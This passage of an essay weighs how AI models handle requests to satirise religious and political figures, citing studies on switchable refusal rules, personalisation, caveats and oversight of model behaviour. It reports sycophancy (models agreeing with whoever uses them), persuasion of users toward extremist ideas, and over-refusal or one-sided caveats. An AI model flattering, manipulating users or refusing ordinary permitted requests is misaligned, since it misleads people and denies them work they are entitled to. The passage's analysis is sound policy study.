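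Written rules are also unreliable in some models. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that a business could switch on and off for topics such as alcohol, betting and horror. When Llama 3.1 8B was given the rules as written instructions, it refused 76.7% of the requests it should have refused with one rule active, but only 44.5% with four. The researchers then trained up to five control tokens for each rule, which are short strings of numbers that the model processes like words. They placed the active rules' tokens in front of the user's request, without changing the model itself. The model then refused nearly everything it should have, and wrongly refused only about 2% to 4% of other requests. This is a small model, and larger ones probably follow written rules better. The rules also covered topics such as alcohol, which are clearer in meaning and easier to recognise than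 mockery or disrespect.

Other designs let the user choose. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes blocking objectively harmful images, such as child abuse material, for everyone and letting personal preferences decide the rest. It recommends that users set those preferences themselves, because a system that guesses them from demographics will stereotype people. This is good advice for pictures of Muhammad. A model that declined to make one because the user's name was Ahmed would be assuming his faith from his name, and he might want the picture for work in art history.

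Letting people adjust the model has costs of its own:

- *Flattery.* According to *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), training on human ratings tends to make a model agree with whoever is using it. A model could then reflect many outlooks across its whole user base while each person hears only their own. The paper wants models to bring disagreement into the open.
- *Persuasion.* *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) warns that a model matched to a user's views is also better at persuading that user, including of extremist ideas. It suggests that people should be able to set how far a model adapts to their views, and to use a version that doesn't adapt at all.
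- *Extra work for minorities.* *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that people who share the dominant norms rarely have to correct the system, while others must do so again and again. They may also have to give up more privacy. A Mormon who wants the model to stop joking about golden plates may first have to say that he is a Mormon.

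Following local norms instead burdens the dissenters who live under them. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a children's publisher disallows a story about a same-sex couple raising a child. A publisher can reasonably choose what to put in its catalogue, and parents can buy other books. If an AI company applied local norms this way to everyone in Egypt, a gay Egyptian or an atheist who wanted the limerick would have no such choice. Under OpenAI's October 2025 text, adapting ChatGPT itself to a place could change only the weakest rules, apart from what the law required. Local manners might then affect whether the model swears, but not whether it treats people fairly.

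Adjustable rules also need a common standard, because somebody has to set the defaults and the fixed list, and most users will probably never change a setting. MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises an argument by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov that none of the leading ways to choose a model's values can justify or legitimise its answers where reasonable people disagree morally. They consider crowdsourcing, training on human ratings and writing a constitution. The philosopher Iason Gabriel is more hopeful. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argues that developers should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than for the true moral principles. On that approach, a default that protected only Muhammad would be hard to defend to a Mormon.

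### When the offended person is not the user

Personal settings do little to settle the dispute over the Muhammad limerick, because the people it offends are mostly not the ones asking for it. The theory behind personalisation can leave those people out altogether. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models a market in which several AI companies serve users with different values. One of its conditions is that what a company wants is roughly a weighted sum of what its users want:

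Uⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ uᵢ, with every λⱼᵢ ≥ 0

Uⱼ is the benefit to company j, uᵢ is the benefit to user i, and λⱼᵢ is the weight the company gives that user. The sum includes only users, so it leaves out a Muslim in Jakarta who has never opened the app, however strongly he feels about what the model writes.

Gabriel made a related objection in a 2025 lecture listed by Oxford Talks. He argued that aligning AI with its users' intentions, or training it to be helpful, honest and harmless, neglects the need to justify a system's actions to everyone they affect. He and Geoff Keeling developed the argument in a paper, listed on Keeling's PhilPeople page, whose title describes alignment as the fair treatment of claims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also treats alignment as balancing several parties' claims. It allows the principles to vary with local custom, but says they should come from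 a fair process of public deliberation.

People can have a claim without getting a veto. Outsiders have a strong claim when the user plans to aim the verse at them. If a user wants a limerick about Muhammad for a Muslim colleague's birthday card, the model should treat the request as possible harassment, as it should with a verse about Marx for a committed Marxist. The man in Jakarta has a weaker claim, because he will never see the text and is offended only by knowing it exists. A fair process could let him argue for a different default without letting him decide what a stranger may read.

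Readers can also protect themselves. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) tested DIY-MOD, a tool that alters posts for one reader and leaves them unchanged for everyone else. Users tell a chatbot what they want to avoid, then adjust the filter's strength. Participants created filters for phobias, trauma and television spoilers, and they wanted altered posts to be clearly marked. Some thought that reporting a post that upset them but broke no rule was useless and unfair to its author. A Muslim could use such a filter to avoid verses that mock Islam without removing them for anyone else, but it wouldn't help someone who objects to the verses existing at all.

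### Responses short of refusal

Besides writing a plain limerick or refusing outright, a model can write the verse with some context, ask a question first, mention a possible problem, or help with a text the user has already drafted.

Context is most useful for the history lesson. A teacher who asks for a picture of Muhammad would benefit from knowing that many Muslims object to any image of him, but that Muslim artists in Persia and the Ottoman Empire painted him. She could then warn the class or choose a historical painting. A portrait of Marx needs no such note, and it is fair to treat the two requests differently because the facts about them differ.

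Adding a caveat to a limerick is harder to justify. If the model introduces the verse about Muhammad with a reminder that Muslims revere him, and writes the one about Marx without comment, the first user almost certainly learns nothing new. Some researchers would count that reminder as a partial refusal. The user can easily delete it, but repeating it millions of times, and only for some creeds, suggests that those creeds' followers deserve more consideration than others. Such caveats are a form of unequal treatment, though a much milder one than refusing one verse and writing the other.

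OpenAI's own examples included unequal caveats. In the October 2025 text, the model writes an argument that Stalin was a good leader but mentions that his regime caused millions of deaths, while its argument for limiting buildings to three storeys has no caveat. The Stalin caveat is easy to defend, because an argument that left out the deaths would mislead the reader. A useful test is whether the model adds a caveat to correct a false impression or only to note that somebody might be upset. Limericks rarely give a false impression, because people don't read them for information.

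The gratuitousness rule almost requires a model to ask about purpose, but the same document's section on illicit behaviour barred models from asking about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. One of its examples of a wrong answer was asking someone who wanted the volume of a spherical bomb whether they planned to build it. People with bad intentions can lie, and everyone else may feel accused. A model that asked "Why do you want this?" only about Muhammad would also be treating his critics as suspects. Asking where the verse will appear is different if the answer would help the model write a better one, because a comedian and a student magazine need different limericks. That question makes as much sense for a limerick about Marx.

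The model can also mention a consequence the user may have missed. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention this, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as the user's decision. If someone wants a rude verse about Muhammad for an office newsletter, the model could point out that colleagues may take it personally, then write it if the user still wants it and isn't targeting anyone.

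An exception for help with existing text would soften the stricter rules. In October 2025 OpenAI required its models to translate, summarise or correct the grammar of text that a user supplied, even if they would not have written it, as long as they added no new prohibited material. Under any of the four rules, a similar exception would let an ex-Muslim have her own satire proofread. But it would help most those who already write well, and a teenager who can't yet put her anger into words would still need a model willing to write the first draft.

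All these responses depend on the model doing what its developer intended. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between developers' published rules and their models' behaviour. A test of any of the four rules should therefore cover these milder responses as well as refusals.
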